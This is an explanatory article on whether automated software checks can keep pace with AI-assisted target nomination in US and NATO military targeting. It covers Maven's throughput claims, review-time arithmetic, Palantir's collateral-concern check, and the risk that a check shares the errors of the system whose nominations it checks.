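# Can automated checks validate military targets as fast as software nominates them?

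## How targets are nominated and checked, and why volume matters

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, rank the choices and match a weapon or some other means to each. Most of the work happens before any aircraft takes off. Analysts nominate a target by proposing a person, object or place for attack. Other staff examine the intelligence behind the proposal, check whether orders and the law of war permit the attack, and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then decides whether to approve the attack.

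In 2017 the US Department of Defense founded Project Maven to apply artificial intelligence to this work. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and helps staff take each one through to a strike. An American official has said the system produces 1,000 recommendations an hour. Only a very large staff could check that many one by one, and some targeting experts hope to automate part of the checking too. An automated check is software that compares a nomination with stored data or a model and reports conflicts. It returns either a flag, which warns that something may count against the target, or a clearance, which means it found no conflicts.

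Two public documents lay out the American procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general manual, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists the steps in order. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg reviewed it, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* describes some of its contents.

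### A warehouse from nomination to approval

Suppose planners think an enemy army stores rocket motors in a warehouse on the edge of a port town. The building can't move, so they can work on it for days or weeks. Officers call this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the current day's operations. It raises the same questions, but planners have less time and often less detail to answer them.

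The nomination begins with an analyst who has satellite images of military trucks at a warehouse's loading doors. Software may have drawn her attention to the trucks. She opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages filed under an identification number, and enters the location, the images and her account of what the building does for the enemy. She assesses whether the warehouse performs a function whose loss would serve the commander's objectives. Any combatant command, military service or supporting agency may submit a nomination.

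The receiving command then runs a quality-control review, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the reviewers to be independent of the submission. The reviewers check the folder for completeness against a written standard. They return an incomplete folder to the nominator with reasons. If the folder passes, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. The reviewers check only the documentation, so a folder can pass and still describe the wrong building.

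In vetting, analysts from the wider intelligence agencies check whether the intelligence is right. They read the folder and the reports behind it, then state how confident they are that the building is what the nominator thinks it is. According to former officials in the Los Angeles Times report, they also look at new imagery and at any disagreement among analysts over what the site is. In the warehouse's case, they might find that the trucks belong to a haulage firm or that the army moved out last spring. This kind of error led to the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, when outdated intelligence still described the building as a naval facility.

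Vetters inform the commander about risk and uncertainty, but he may attack regardless of their answers, and he may decide not to ask them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff standards of 2016 let commanders forgo vetting but advised against it, warning of a significant increase in operational risk. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs called vetting "an optional process", reserved for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both civilian and military uses. They reasoned that vetting everything would strain the intelligence agencies and take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The April 2026 revision still describes the step as optional, the Los Angeles Times reported, although one former senior intelligence official told its reporters that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

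So American doctrine was already limiting this check in 2018 because there were too few analysts. But a commander who vets only the doubtful cases must know which ones are doubtful, and a mistake that everyone has accepted for years will not look doubtful to him.

Operations officers and lawyers then validate the target, which means checking whether the force may attack the warehouse if it does hold rocket motors. They compare the folder with the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force) and the law of war. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated officer, often the general or admiral in charge of operations, makes the decision. Until then the warehouse is only a candidate. If approved, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if there are conditions, such as a ban on using cluster munitions or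 a requirement to consult another agency first.

Officers validate the warehouse twice, first for planning and then, closer to the attack, for engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the two decisions separate because circumstances change, and planners should not drop a military site from their plans merely because an attack today would endanger too many people. Approval for planning therefore does little to establish whether the target will be valid on the day of the strike.

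A targeteer, the specialist who prepares target material, also checks whether the warehouse or any of its neighbours is on the no-strike list. The list covers protected sites such as hospitals, schools, religious buildings and the embassies of countries outside the war. It is stored in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a 1980s system that the Pentagon is replacing, years late, with one called MARS. The 2016 sequence has no separate numbered step for this search. A listed hospital or school can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and a person has to judge whether that has happened.

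Trained and certified staff produce the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm that a particular attack would cause. They need to know the weapon, the point it will hit, the surrounding buildings and who is likely to be there. The estimate holds only for that combination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that fairly small changes in an attack can alter its estimated effects, so a heavier bomb or a new aimpoint requires a new estimate.

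The legal adviser now knows the weapon, the aimpoint and the estimated harm, which were not available at the first validation. The adviser checks these against the law of war, the rules of engagement and any agreements with host countries, and advises whether this attack would be lawful, but does not decide whether to carry it out. The law of war includes a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out in treaty form.

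The commander decides which targets to attack, usually for a whole list at once. Subordinate commands propose their validated targets for a set period, such as one day's air operations, a step that doctrine confusingly also calls "nomination". Staff merge the proposals into one ranked draft and draw a line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out, so a target may be lawful and well understood and still fall below it. The commander then weighs the ranking, the risks and the available forces to decide whether a given target, such as a warehouse, is worth attacking now.

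### Which of these steps software could take over

Vetting and validation can fail separately. Vetters may be right that the army stores rocket motors in a warehouse, but attacking it may still be unlawful because an aid agency has rented half the floor and the expected deaths would be excessive. Or the lawyers may reason correctly about a rocket store when the building is actually a furniture depot. The lawyers will not notice this mistake unless one of them happens to question the folder, because validation starts from the intelligence staff's description. The damage estimate also depends on that description, since people occupy a depot and a school in different numbers and at different hours.

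Most of the automated checks now under discussion either verify facts about a target or look it up in a list. One idea in the Los Angeles Times report is to compare a nomination with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any anomaly to a person. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a list check in Maven's display, where blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Both checks compare one record with another, which computers do well, provided the record they check against is correct.

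Software could also handle parts of validation. If the restricted target list rules out cluster munitions for the warehouse, software can flag a plan that uses them. It is much harder to see how a program would decide whether the expected deaths are excessive for the military gain, or whether the commander's guidance, written for last week's situation, still covers this building. Those questions call for legal judgment and someone with the authority to accept a risk, so an automated clearance at the vetting stage would not answer them.

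### Where NATO practice differs

NATO allies follow a similar cycle, but with less uniform rules. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's 2021 joint targeting doctrine. It defines a target more narrowly than the alliance does and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means, while the American definition requires that the target perform a function for the adversary. Two headquarters could therefore count different numbers of targets in the same town.

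Allied governments also keep some targeting decisions for themselves. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes a British system in which a Targeting and Effects Directive sets out what forces may target and who may decide, while ministers and senior officials keep the most sensitive cases. Someone with the right authority must accept any risk of civilian casualties after staff have quantified it and tried to reduce it. Faster software would shorten the wait for a minister's decision only if ministers also reviewed cases faster or delegated more of them.

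NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011, far fewer than in the recent American figures, according to *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025). Hart blames, among other things, a small pool of accredited targeteers, old systems, and legal and policy friction between members. A retired British air vice-marshal who worked on the Libya operation, he wants NATO to increase its capacity more than tenfold without adding staff. He now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends, so he may have a conflict of interest.

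### What the throughput figures count

Most claims about speed are based on the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the best outline of it. The software company Palantir built the platform, which gathers intelligence into a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. An official told a conference in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

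The best-known productivity figure comes from Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people and Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco drew on unattributed interviews from 2023 and early 2024 and on a visit to a Scarlet Dragon exercise. These exercises range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, which have no civilians living nearby. The comparison gives staff numbers but no number of targets, error rate or explanation of what "performance" meant. CSIS and Tom's Hardware both repeat it without adding evidence. CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up decisions with no loss of rigour, but the main measure it offers is this same comparison.

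In 2024 Probasco reported that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a Palantir conference that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits a report in The Register. Whitworth was speaking at the manufacturer's own event, and he described Maven's capacity rather than its actual output. At most, the recommendations are all nominations, but some may only match a weapon to a target that the staff already have.

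The third figure comes from the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS state that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Tom's Hardware, citing SpaceNews, reports that 1,000 targets were "processed" in the same period, which could include targets nobody attacked. Tollast and colleagues mention reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, but one target may take several strikes. All three accounts are second-hand, and only the forces involved could have made the counts. The order of magnitude is believable, though, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a compatible total. Harper reported him as saying that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day on average.

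None of these figures shows how many nominations people approved or rejected. The approval rate would be the most useful measure of human review. If staff approve nearly everything the software proposes, either the proposals are excellent or the review is cursory, and the public figures cannot show which.

### The hours that review would take

Suppose a careful reviewer needs 30 minutes for each nomination, a modest assumption for a folder with several years of imagery. A thousand nominations would then take 500 staff hours. A cell of 20 people would need 25 hours without a break to review what Whitworth claims Maven could produce in one. To keep up, each of them would have to review a nomination every 72 seconds.

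| Volume | What it counts | Review at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 a day, Libya, 2011 (Hart) | Targets that NATO handled | 10–15 hours a day |
| About 342 a day, Iran, 2026 (Harper) | Targets struck, averaged over 38 days | 171 hours a day |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours, Iran, 2026 (CSIS) | Targets struck | More than 500 hours |
| 3,000 a day (Tollast and colleagues) | Targets that one European general would like to identify | 1,500 hours a day |
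| 1,000 an hour (Tom's Hardware) | Recommendations that Maven can reportedly generate | 500 hours for every hour of output |

The table suggests that human review is more feasible in some cases than in others. About 21 people on eight-hour shifts could give half an hour to each of the 342 targets that US forces struck on an average day in Iran. That is a small staff for a campaign of that size, although the figure leaves out the nominations that reviewers would reject. Tollast and colleagues attribute the opening tempo to decades of accumulated data, and reviewers could have vetted many fixed sites months before the first day, though they would have had to check them again before the attack. Human review becomes impossible only if commanders mean to act on nominations about as fast as software can produce them.

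People disagree about how to check targets when software nominates more than people can review. Supporters of automation would have software search the lists, estimate the harm and compare the intelligence for every nomination, because many would otherwise get no check at all. Critics object that these checks use the same data as the nominating system, so a false entry can produce both the nomination and its clearance. Others would keep the software but consider a check independent only if separate people carry it out using separate data.

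## The case for automating the checks

Supporters of automation argue that in many strikes on the wrong people, somebody already had the information that would have stopped the attack, but nobody consulted it in time. Software can search more records than a reviewer can, and can do this for every nomination rather than only the doubtful ones. Software that can only object to targets, and never propose them, cannot itself add a bad one. Staff can then concentrate on the nominations it flags. Researchers at CNA, engineers at Palantir and a retired air force general each make part of this case, though no single author makes all of it.

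### What CNA found in about 2,000 incidents

CNA, an American research organisation, has studied civilian casualties for the US military since the Iraq war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents, mostly from Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

The method came from research into friendly fire. CNA's analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, digital records from combat systems and press accounts, then compared many incidents to find recurring causes. In Afghanistan they did this during the war, and added information from civil society groups where they could get it. They also tracked the share of strikes that harmed civilians, which let them tell whether harm had risen because the way forces operated had become more dangerous or because there were more strikes that month.

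US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target. The reconstructions showed that in about half the cases the target itself was civilian. Lewis and Ilachinski call this misidentification. It happens when troops misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or attach correct intelligence to the wrong person. For example, a drone crew may follow a fighter's car, lose it in traffic and pick up a similar one. In the other cases the target was valid but civilians nearby were hurt, usually because nobody had expected them to be there.

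Several of these causes fit the claim that the information existed. Staff may estimate collateral damage from images taken weeks before an attack, and have newer ones by the day it happens. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process or tool for comparing the old images with the new. Crews also miss a red cross on a roof because they are concentrating on a threat, or because an infrared camera makes colours hard to tell apart.

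The clearest case is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The crew believed they were attacking a suicide bomber, but the driver worked for an aid organisation registered with the US Agency for International Development. He had reportedly stopped at the organisation's premises that day. American analysts compare a suspect's stops with suspected enemy locations, but they had no equivalent process for places that would suggest a driver was harmless. A search of the agency's records might have given the crew a reason to wait.

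Lewis and Ilachinski don't say how many of the 2,000 incidents were like this, so their work is better evidence for "some wrongful strikes" than for "many". A large share of misidentifications would leave no evidence in a database. In one near miss they describe, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. No stored record would have shown that the two were children, which the crew saw after moving to another vantage point.

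To find uses for AI, the pair drew up a grid of 26 things a military can do to protect civilians and 33 kinds of AI application, and marked each pairing that seemed useful. Every one of the 26 had at least two marks. They made these judgments themselves, so the grid is closer to a structured brainstorm than to a finding. From it and the record of past incidents they picked four alerts to develop first:

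- an alert when people move into the area around a target
- an alert when new imagery differs from the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate
- an alert when the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew began with
- an alert when a protective symbol, such as a red crescent, is visible

They tested none of these, though they mention that Australian forces had run field experiments on recognising symbols. The alerts would also work mostly on fresh imagery close to the time of attack, so they would do little to catch a nomination that was wrong from the start. The more relevant proposal for that problem is a "civilian pattern of life", a record of where civilians live, work and gather that staff could compare with signs of enemy activity.

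After CNA's 2009 analysis, commanders in Afghanistan revised their directive on air strikes and their guidance for checkpoints, and CNA measured a 20 percent fall in civilian harm within a year. This shows that learning from past errors can save lives, but the improvement came from new orders, so it is not evidence that software would do the same.

### How Palantir's check works

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* gives the fullest public account of an automated check in a targeting system. It describes a June 2025 Palantir demonstration of the company's Collateral Concern Check, which searches for places near a proposed target where civilians might gather, such as schools, hospitals and housing.

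A command first chooses which data sets the software will search. These always include the global no-strike list, and the command can add others for a particular operation. Palantir's *Collateral Concern List*, a page of technical documentation, describes each list as a collection of places that staff can consult while developing a target, with links to guidance. Palantir's *Collateral Concern Candidate* adds that one place can belong to several lists. A clinic could therefore appear on both the global list and one a command had compiled from aid agencies' reports.

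The command then sets a radius, and the software searches the chosen data for everything within that distance of the target. The command also decides how many checks operators must run and at what stages. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns* describes the check as "a deliberate step in the targeting process" that comes before anyone approves an operation.

An optional AI tool can extend the search to news reports, aid workers' PDFs, photographs, videos and social media posts. These contain much of what is known about civilians in a war zone, but an ordinary database search can't read them. The tool proposes detections, such as signs that people are sheltering in a building. A user confirms or rejects each one, and later checks include the confirmed detections.

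The no-strike list might include a clinic 300 metres from the warehouse on the edge of the port town, and a relief agency's report from last week might mention families sleeping in the warehouse's loading bay. A hurried targeteer would probably find the clinic and miss the report. If the AI tool picks out the sentence about the families and the targeteer confirms it, the next check will flag the warehouse itself.

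Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commands need such sources partly because the no-strike list can be out of date. This is the best support for the claim that software can consult more sources than people can. The documents already exist, and nobody has time to read them for each of several hundred targets.

Palantir has published no error rates for the check, though, and the results depend heavily on the settings. In a city with five listed sites per square kilometre, scattered at random, a search within 100 metres would flag about 15 percent of targets, and a search within 500 metres about 98 percent. The wider search would send nearly every nomination to a person, which defeats the purpose of automating the check, but the narrower one would miss a school 150 metres away. Palantir leaves the choice to the command, and a command short of reviewers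 has a reason to choose the smaller radius.

The software can also search only data that has been collected. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, written by a former staff member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, describes an "acute civilian data deficit". Militaries hold enormous amounts of data on enemy forces but comparatively little on aid organisations, electricity networks or where displaced people have gone. The author still favours automation, including no-strike lists that update as conditions change, but argues that governments must build the datasets first.

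### Checks that can only object

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out an early version of this idea in the late 2000s. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It was designed for armed robots that might fire without a person's approval. When another part of the robot's software proposed an attack, the governor would check it against stored constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block it if it broke a prohibition. The robot's orders also had to provide a basis for the attack, so the default was to hold fire.

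Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation, where the programmers supplied the facts. In a war, the robot would have to identify a building as a hospital before a rule about hospitals could stop an attack. In current American checks, unlike in Arkin's design, a person receives the objection and can overrule it.

Software can apply some simple rules without understanding the scene. Palantir's *Target Selection Standard* lets a command set the largest acceptable error in a target's location, in metres, and the greatest acceptable age of the intelligence, in seconds. If the limit for a mobile rocket launcher is ten minutes, a sighting from half an hour ago fails however confident the analyst was. A rule like this can stop an attack on a place the launcher has left, but it can't detect that the vehicle was actually a fuel lorry.

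Checking targets against public maps, as proposed in the Los Angeles Times report, would address that sort of mistake for buildings. If a target folder describes a naval store and the map shows a primary school at the same coordinates, the software would flag the conflict. The lookup takes little computation, and mapmakers usually work from different sources than an intelligence agency does. The Maven system gained a checking function after Minab.

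A public map is much better for raising doubts about a target than for removing them. Many buildings have no label, particularly in poor or closed countries, so a military warehouse and an apartment block may look the same. Staff might take a blank spot on the map as a sign that no civilians are there. Owners and users can also add false labels, so an enemy could mark a barracks as a clinic. This is less dangerous, because a person could spend some time comparing the label with other evidence. A force would also need its own copy of the map, since sending coordinates to a public service could reveal where it planned to strike.

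### The hours a check could save

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An automated check flags 90 percent of the wrong ones, which is 45, and misses five. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 valid targets, or about 48. If staff spend 30 minutes on each nomination they review, the roughly 93 flagged ones take about 46 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

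Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told CBS News in *How the military is using AI in war* (March 2026) that US forces were processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. He spoke as an outside expert, without an official's access to the count. If he is about right, six people working eight-hour shifts could review a day's flags, while full review would take 63 people.

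The check also makes each hour of review more productive. Staff see 45 of the wrong targets in 46 hours of reviewing flagged nominations, but would expect to see only four or five if they spent the same time on nominations picked at random. Nearly half the flags point to a real error, so reviewers have good reason to take each one seriously.

These error rates are invented, and the result changes when they do.

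| Share of wrong targets flagged | Share of valid targets flagged | Total flags | Review time | Wrong targets cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about 93 | 46 hours | 5 |
| 90% | 20% | 235 | 118 hours | 5 |
| 50% | 5% | about 73 | 36 hours | 25 |

The last row shows why time saved is a poor measure of how well a check works. Software that misses half the errors produces fewer flags, so its users finish sooner and may think it works better. They would discover the problem only by reviewing a sample of the targets it cleared, which would use up some of the time saved.

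The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise a real error once the software has flagged it. If they dismiss one in five of the 45 correct flags, nine more bad targets get through and the total rises from five to 14. And it assumes that the check is equally likely to catch any of the 50 errors. A check that uses the same false record as the nominating software will tend to miss the errors that record caused, which would make the assumed catch rate of 90 percent much too high.

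### How a veto can still do harm

A check that can only veto targets can prevent wrongful strikes but can't cause them. With the check, staff approve the same targets they would have approved without it, minus the flagged ones they drop.

The proof holds only if A stays the same, and commanders may change A once they have the check. Suppose people reviewing all 1,000 nominations catch 48 of the 50 errors and miss two. If the command adds the check and keeps full review, the check may catch one of those two. If the command instead uses the check to justify reviewing only flagged nominations, people never see the five errors the software didn't flag. The force then attacks at least five wrong targets instead of two, even though the software only flags targets.

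A command might instead keep all its reviewers and attack more targets. The 500 hours that once covered 1,000 nominations would now cover the flags from about 10,800 nominations. At five missed errors per thousand nominations, the command would attack about 54 wrong targets.

Whether that is better or worse depends on what the force would have done without the check. If it would have attacked all 10,800 with no review, it would have hit 540 wrong targets, and the check prevented 486 of those strikes. If it would have stopped at 1,000 because it couldn't review more, the check allowed 52 wrongful strikes that would not otherwise have happened. Advocates of automation usually have the first case in mind and critics the second. American doctrine gives the advocates some support, since it already lets commanders skip vetting. But armies that want 1,000 decisions an hour are unlikely to use all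 the time they save for more careful review.

The cut-off line on the ranked target list creates a smaller version of the problem. If a flag removes a target above the line, the first target below the line takes its place, and that one may be wrong too. A fairly accurate check still lowers the total number of errors, but a family living beside the replacement target would be in danger because the check flagged a different target.

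A command could guard against these effects by fixing its level of human review before it installs a check, and by recording what happens to each flag. Some of the tools for this exist. Palantir's sales brochure *Target Workbench* describes a change log and settings that require particular approvals for sensitive targets. But a command can easily loosen those approval requirements later.

### The cost of slow approval

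Delays caused by careful review can also kill people. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb in the opening stages. He blames the restrictions for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

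Deptula welcomes automated tools, but his examples support them less than they seem to. He attributes the delays to policy, not to a lack of intelligence or technology. In Syria, strikes on some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. No check can provide that, and even in the favourable example above, about one in 180 cleared nominations is wrong. Software would have shortened the wait only if leaders had accepted its results as good enough to relax their rules. It is also hard to say how many lives an earlier strike would have saved, because nobody knows what the Taliban would have done under another leader.

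Another airman's story shows the value of waiting. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was escorting an army convoy in an F-16 when the convoy came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb them in self-defence. He held off because the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings and he could see that the convoy was not taking losses. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. A check of the rules of engagement would have allowed the bombing. A radius search would have flagged the neighbouring buildings, but he already knew about those, and he still had to judge whether the troops could hold out for a while.

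Deptula also doubts that these tools would suit a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war, and says he would not use the tools to stop an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait. He argues that a Chinese missile commander would be in a deep bunker far from civilians, so collateral damage would not be an issue. The case for automation is strongest when there are too many targets for people to check, but Deptula, who supports the tools, doubts they would suit the war with the most targets.

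Deptula's reasoning works for ships at sea and remote bunkers, but he also talks about cutting lines of communication on the mainland, which include railways, bridges and ports in cities. An anonymous defence official told the magazine that the risk to civilians rises whenever a force relies on speed, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. It would make more sense to use light checks for a fleet and thorough ones for a railway junction than to drop the checks for the whole war.

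Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve militaries' record. But she told the magazine she sees "a tension" between the speed AI offers and the time staff need to understand who lives around a target. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposals would allow more time. They suggest that software could automatically pause an attack when it detects warning signs, so the crew can look again.

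### What the Pentagon promises for its Agent Network

The Pentagon's recent announcements have been much more specific about speed. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that on 25 June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled a system of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, and their first uses include "predictive targeting". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying technology for the system.

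In the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". They contrast this with traditional targeting, which they call slow. They also say that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

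The officials promise rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, and they list "the reduction of collateral risk" among the project's priorities. They do not mention a search of no-strike lists, an estimate of civilian harm, or a comparison with independent intelligence. They also do not say how long a commander should spend on an option that took seconds to produce. The network may well include checks that the Department of War chose not to describe in a press release. Since the network builds on the same Palantir technology as Maven, connecting it to the Collateral Concern Check should be feasible.

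The same imbalance appears in spending. Tom's Hardware reported that the 2026 defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft and $1.2 billion for supporting software. The Just Security article reported finding no Pentagon programme devoted to AI for protecting civilians or complying with the law of war. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in reducing civilian harm. They considered the technology within reach and called the rest "a matter of will".

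## The objection that the checks share the nominating system's errors

The favourable figures for automated checking are based on the assumption that a check catches nine in ten wrong nominations, whatever caused the error. Critics object that the same false database entry can lead the software to nominate a target and the check to clear it. The two would then agree whatever the target really was, so their agreement is not evidence that the nomination is correct.

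A check that wrongly clears a target can also make officers less cautious. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, warns that software may pass on an old misclassification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who would have hesitated over a single ten-year-old label may stop worrying once a second program has cleared the target.

### How a nomination and its check come to share an error

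Suppose the warehouse on the edge of the port town is really a furniture depot. The army rented it until three years ago, and the database still lists it as a naval store. The nominating software links that entry to trucks at the loading doors. The check then compares the target folder with the same outdated database and finds a match.

The nominating and checking programs may use the same model, or models trained on much the same data. An image-recognition model trained on pictures of army trucks in desert paint might label any tan truck as military. A check that used the same model would repeat the mistake, even on a new photograph.

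Circular reporting occurs when one source reaches analysts by several paths and looks like several sources. Suppose an informant tells both an American agency and an allied service that a warehouse holds rocket motors. The ally passes the claim on without naming him, and a weekly summary repeats it. A program that counts matching reports would then find three, all from the same informant.

Independent reports can raise confidence much more than copies of one report. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the depot held rocket motors before anyone reported them, and that an informant is four times as likely to report them if they are there as if they are not. One report raises the chance to 50 percent. Three equally reliable independent reports would raise it to 94 percent, but three copies of one report leave it at 50. Agencies often conceal their sources, so the staff who receive the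 reports can't always tell whether they are independent. A nomination can also be counted as evidence for itself. If an analyst enters the depot in a database as a "suspected rocket store" while she is still working on it, her entry may turn up in a later search and be counted as support.

Programs with separate data and separate models can still rely on the same assumption about what a target looks like. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that treats all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets after fighters misuse one. It also warns that biased data could lead software to class every civilian man as a combatant. A nominating program might use phone records and its check might use drone footage, but if the developers of both took regular visits to a barracks as a sign of military service,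 both programs would pick out a man who delivers bread there. An up-to-date property register would prevent a strike on the furniture depot, but not on the delivery man. Programs that rate people by their likeness to known militants, as the Israeli army's Lavender reportedly did, could share the same kind of error.

### A definition of independence

A check is independent of a particular kind of error if it is no more likely to miss that error because the nominating system made it. Let M stand for the check clearing a target that it should have flagged, and let R stand for the nominating system having proposed the target for one particular wrong reason, such as an outdated record. The check is independent of that error if

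P(M | R) = P(M)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(M) is the check's miss rate over all unsuitable targets, including those the nominating system would never propose. P(M | R) is its miss rate over unsuitable targets nominated for reason R. If a check misses 10 percent of all unsuitable targets but every one nominated because of an outdated record, P(M) is 0.1 and P(M | R) is 1 when R is the outdated record.

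The definition names a reason because a check can be independent of some errors and not others. Software that compares the coordinates in a target folder with a database will catch a digit an analyst mistyped, but not an error in the database itself. A manufacturer that tested the software mostly on typing mistakes could honestly report a high catch rate, but that figure would reveal very little about errors from outdated entries.

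The same quantities show how strongly a clearance supports the conclusion that a target is valid. In the earlier example, the check cleared 95 percent of valid targets and 10 percent of wrong ones. A clearance was therefore useful evidence, because it was 9.5 times as likely for a valid target as for a wrong one. If the errors come from a record that the check also uses, the check clears 95 percent of valid targets and all of the wrong ones. A clearance then gives the commander no reason to think that the target is valid.

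### What shared errors do to the example

In that example, the check cleared five of the 50 wrong targets among 1,000 nominations. If 30 of the 50 errors came from a record that the check also uses, it would clear all 30. It would still flag 18 of the other 20, so it would clear 32 wrong targets in total.

| Checks in use | Wrong targets flagged | Total flags | Review time | Wrong targets cleared |
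|---|---|---|---|---|
| One independent check | 45 | about 93 | 46 hours | 5 |
| One check that uses the false record | 18 | about 66 | 33 hours | 32 |
| Two checks that both use the false record | about 20 | about 112 | 56 hours | about 30 |

The second check in the last row is as accurate as the first, and its false alarms fall on different targets. It adds about 47 flags and 23 hours of review and finds about two more errors. Two fully independent checks would have left less than one wrong target on average.

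Staff would probably prefer the check that shares the nominating software's errors, because it gives them 66 flags to review instead of 93. They might notice the problem from the share of flags that point to a real error, which is only 27 percent, compared with nearly half for the independent check. But they would have to know what share to expect, and a low one could also mean that the nominating software had improved.

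Before the check, one nomination in 20 was wrong. An independent check reduces the error rate among cleared targets to about one in 180, while a check that relies on the same false record as the nomination reduces it only to about one in 29. A commander who mistakes the second kind of check for the first will attack more than six times as many wrong targets as he expects.

The figure of 30 is invented, like the others, and the result depends heavily on it. If only ten of the 50 errors came from the shared record, the check would clear 14 wrong targets. The objection therefore needs evidence that supposedly separate processes often fail together, and most of that evidence comes from outside the armed forces.

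### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer with N-version programming. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions at once and accept the answer that most of them gave. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 cases would fail together only once in a million.

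Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared every output with that of a well-tested reference program.

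Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Based on the reported statistics, there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of versions illustrates this definition of dependence. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed all of them too. Version 20 failed less than 0.1 percent of the full million cases, so it was about 1,000 times as likely as usual to fail on the cases that version 8 failed. This pair was extreme, and many other pairs never failed together.

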